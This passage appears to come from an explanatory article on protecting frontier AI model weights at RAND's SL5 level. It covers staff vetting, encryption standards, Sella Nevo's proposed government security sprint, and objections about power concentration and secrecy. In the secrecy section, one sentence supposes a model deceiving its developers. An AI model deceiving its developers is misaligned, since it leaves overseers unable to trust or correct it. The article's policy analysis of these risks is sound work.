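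Vetting is the most difficult of these because a company can't simply ask for security clearances. According to RAND, a US clearance requires sponsorship by a government agency and official duties that call for access to classified information. Model weights belong to a company and are not classified, so guarding them doesn't qualify a researcher. Thiergart and colleagues see three ways around this. The company could take on classified government work, the government could agree to share information, or lawmakers could create a new power to vet AI staff. The last has a precedent, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has special rules for screening people at nuclear plants.

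The SL5 draft requires links between sites to use encryption devices that meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a public US standard. Government bodies and their contractors can buy devices with the NSA's stricter "Type 1" certification. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether the public standard is enough against the attackers they assume. They also mention the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the government obtains chips from approved factories. Companies can use it only if they work for the government. The programme would probably help more with small security components than with AI chips, which very few factories can make.

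Threat reports are valuable because a company sees only its own side of an attack. If a foreign agency decides to recruit an engineer, the company may notice nothing until the engineer behaves oddly. An intelligence service watching the agency could know months earlier, but its report would be classified, so somebody at the company would need a clearance to read it.

RAND's list of attacks also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover of the building. A company's guards can hold off burglars but not an army. The company can still reduce what the attackers gain by encrypting the stored weights and using chips that erase their keys when someone tampers with them. Soldiers who capture the building may then find only unreadable drives. The company must practice this procedure and keep another well-protected copy of the weights, because a false alarm would also destroy the keys.

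### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, has proposed that the US government supply what is missing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the plan. Under it, the White House would spend two to three years coordinating the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the main research funders.

Nevo thinks companies won't do enough on their own, for the same two reasons as Brundage: most of the harm falls on other people, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $500 million programme would lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The programme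 would prevent an expected $2.2 billion in losses, but only $200 million of that would be the company's, so the company would turn it down.

As evidence, he cites the companies' own policies, such as Google DeepMind's plan to meet only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. He also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who must test and approve tools before relying on them.

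The plan has five parts:

- **Software:** the NSA would help companies search their code for flaws, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs automatically and prove that they work as intended.
- **Hardware:** the government would share more of its technology against tampering, fund better chips, trace where components come from, and perhaps build up a reserve of critical parts.
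- **People:** agencies would design a screening process for AI staff and give threatened employees someone to call.
- **Buildings:** the government would study and then build an SL5 data centre.
- **Operations:** intelligence agencies would send companies regular and emergency warnings, and government hackers would attack important AI systems every three months.

The building is the most expensive part. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could also protect a model found to be dangerous only after training. The full site would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and run it with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

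Moving a model into an emergency shelter protects it only from later theft. If a company trains the model for months on an SL3 network before moving it into an SL5 building, a state may already have a copy. To protect a model from the start, someone has to predict before training that it will be worth protecting, or build a site large enough to train it in.

The quarterly attacks would provide the evidence that SL5 currently lacks, since commercial testers can't imitate a state that has spies and knows of secret software flaws. But gaining much confidence from them would take a long time. If the government attacked twelve times over three years and failed every time, each attack could still have had as high as a 22 percent chance of success, because twelve such attacks would all fail about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The testers would learn more from recording how far each attack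 got than from counting successes.

Nevo stresses that the aim is "optionality". The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, so the programme by itself wouldn't slow anyone down. That makes the programme easier to accept, but it doesn't fully answer his own point about competition. Even with better tools, security would still slow a company down somewhat, so a careful company would fall behind a careless one. At some point a government would have to require the tools or pay companies to use them, and Nevo leaves that choice open.

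### The case against a larger government role

The most serious worry is concentration of power. A government that owns the building, decides who may enter and has its own hackers inside the defences would be well placed to take control of the models. If those models can do the work of thousands of researchers or hackers, a few officials could gain power that courts and legislatures would struggle to check.

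People who favour government help can reply that a government could own the building without controlling what runs in it. The SL5 draft already suggests splitting a key between two people, and the government and the company could split one in the same way, so that neither could copy or run a model alone. This would work against an official who wanted to use a model secretly, but much less well against a government that openly ordered the company to hand over its half. Supporters can also point out that weak security doesn't keep models from governments, since a foreign government may steal them.

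A second objection is that secrecy would shut out independent scrutiny. If evaluators needed clearances, an agency would have to sponsor them, and it could decline to sponsor its critics. An employee who learned that a model was deceiving its developers might break the law by telling anyone outside. In Europe, the Code requires companies to give the AI Office their full reports on each model, but lets them remove whatever their national security laws require them to. The AI Office could therefore see less if the US government classified more.

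A government could classify narrowly, keeping a building's layout and list of guards secret while the results of alignment tests remain public. It could also give security clearances to a group of outside evaluators in advance, for terms that no single agency could cut short. These arrangements might not last, because officials rarely get into trouble for classifying too much but may for releasing the wrong document. Overclassification would hurt misalignment research more than security research, because misalignment research relies more on open publication.

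The agencies also have mixed motives. The NSA defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and it might want a company's models for its own operations. The software flaws it keeps secret are useful only until someone fixes them. Nevo wants companies to fix critical findings quickly, so an agency could lose its best flaw by using it in a test, and would be tempted to use its second-best instead. The agencies are themselves vulnerable to theft, as the leaks of the CIA's hacking tools showed.

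These objections apply much more to some parts of the plan than to others. A government could soon start providing better encryption devices, help with vetting and warnings about foreign spies. These measures leave the company in charge of its models and pose little danger to anyone's liberty, though vetting needs some care because many of the people who build the models are not US citizens. The government-owned data centre raises nearly all the hard questions about power and scrutiny, and it would take years to build. Lawmakers could use that time to settle who holds the keys and which findings must stay public, before the data centre contains a model worth seizing.
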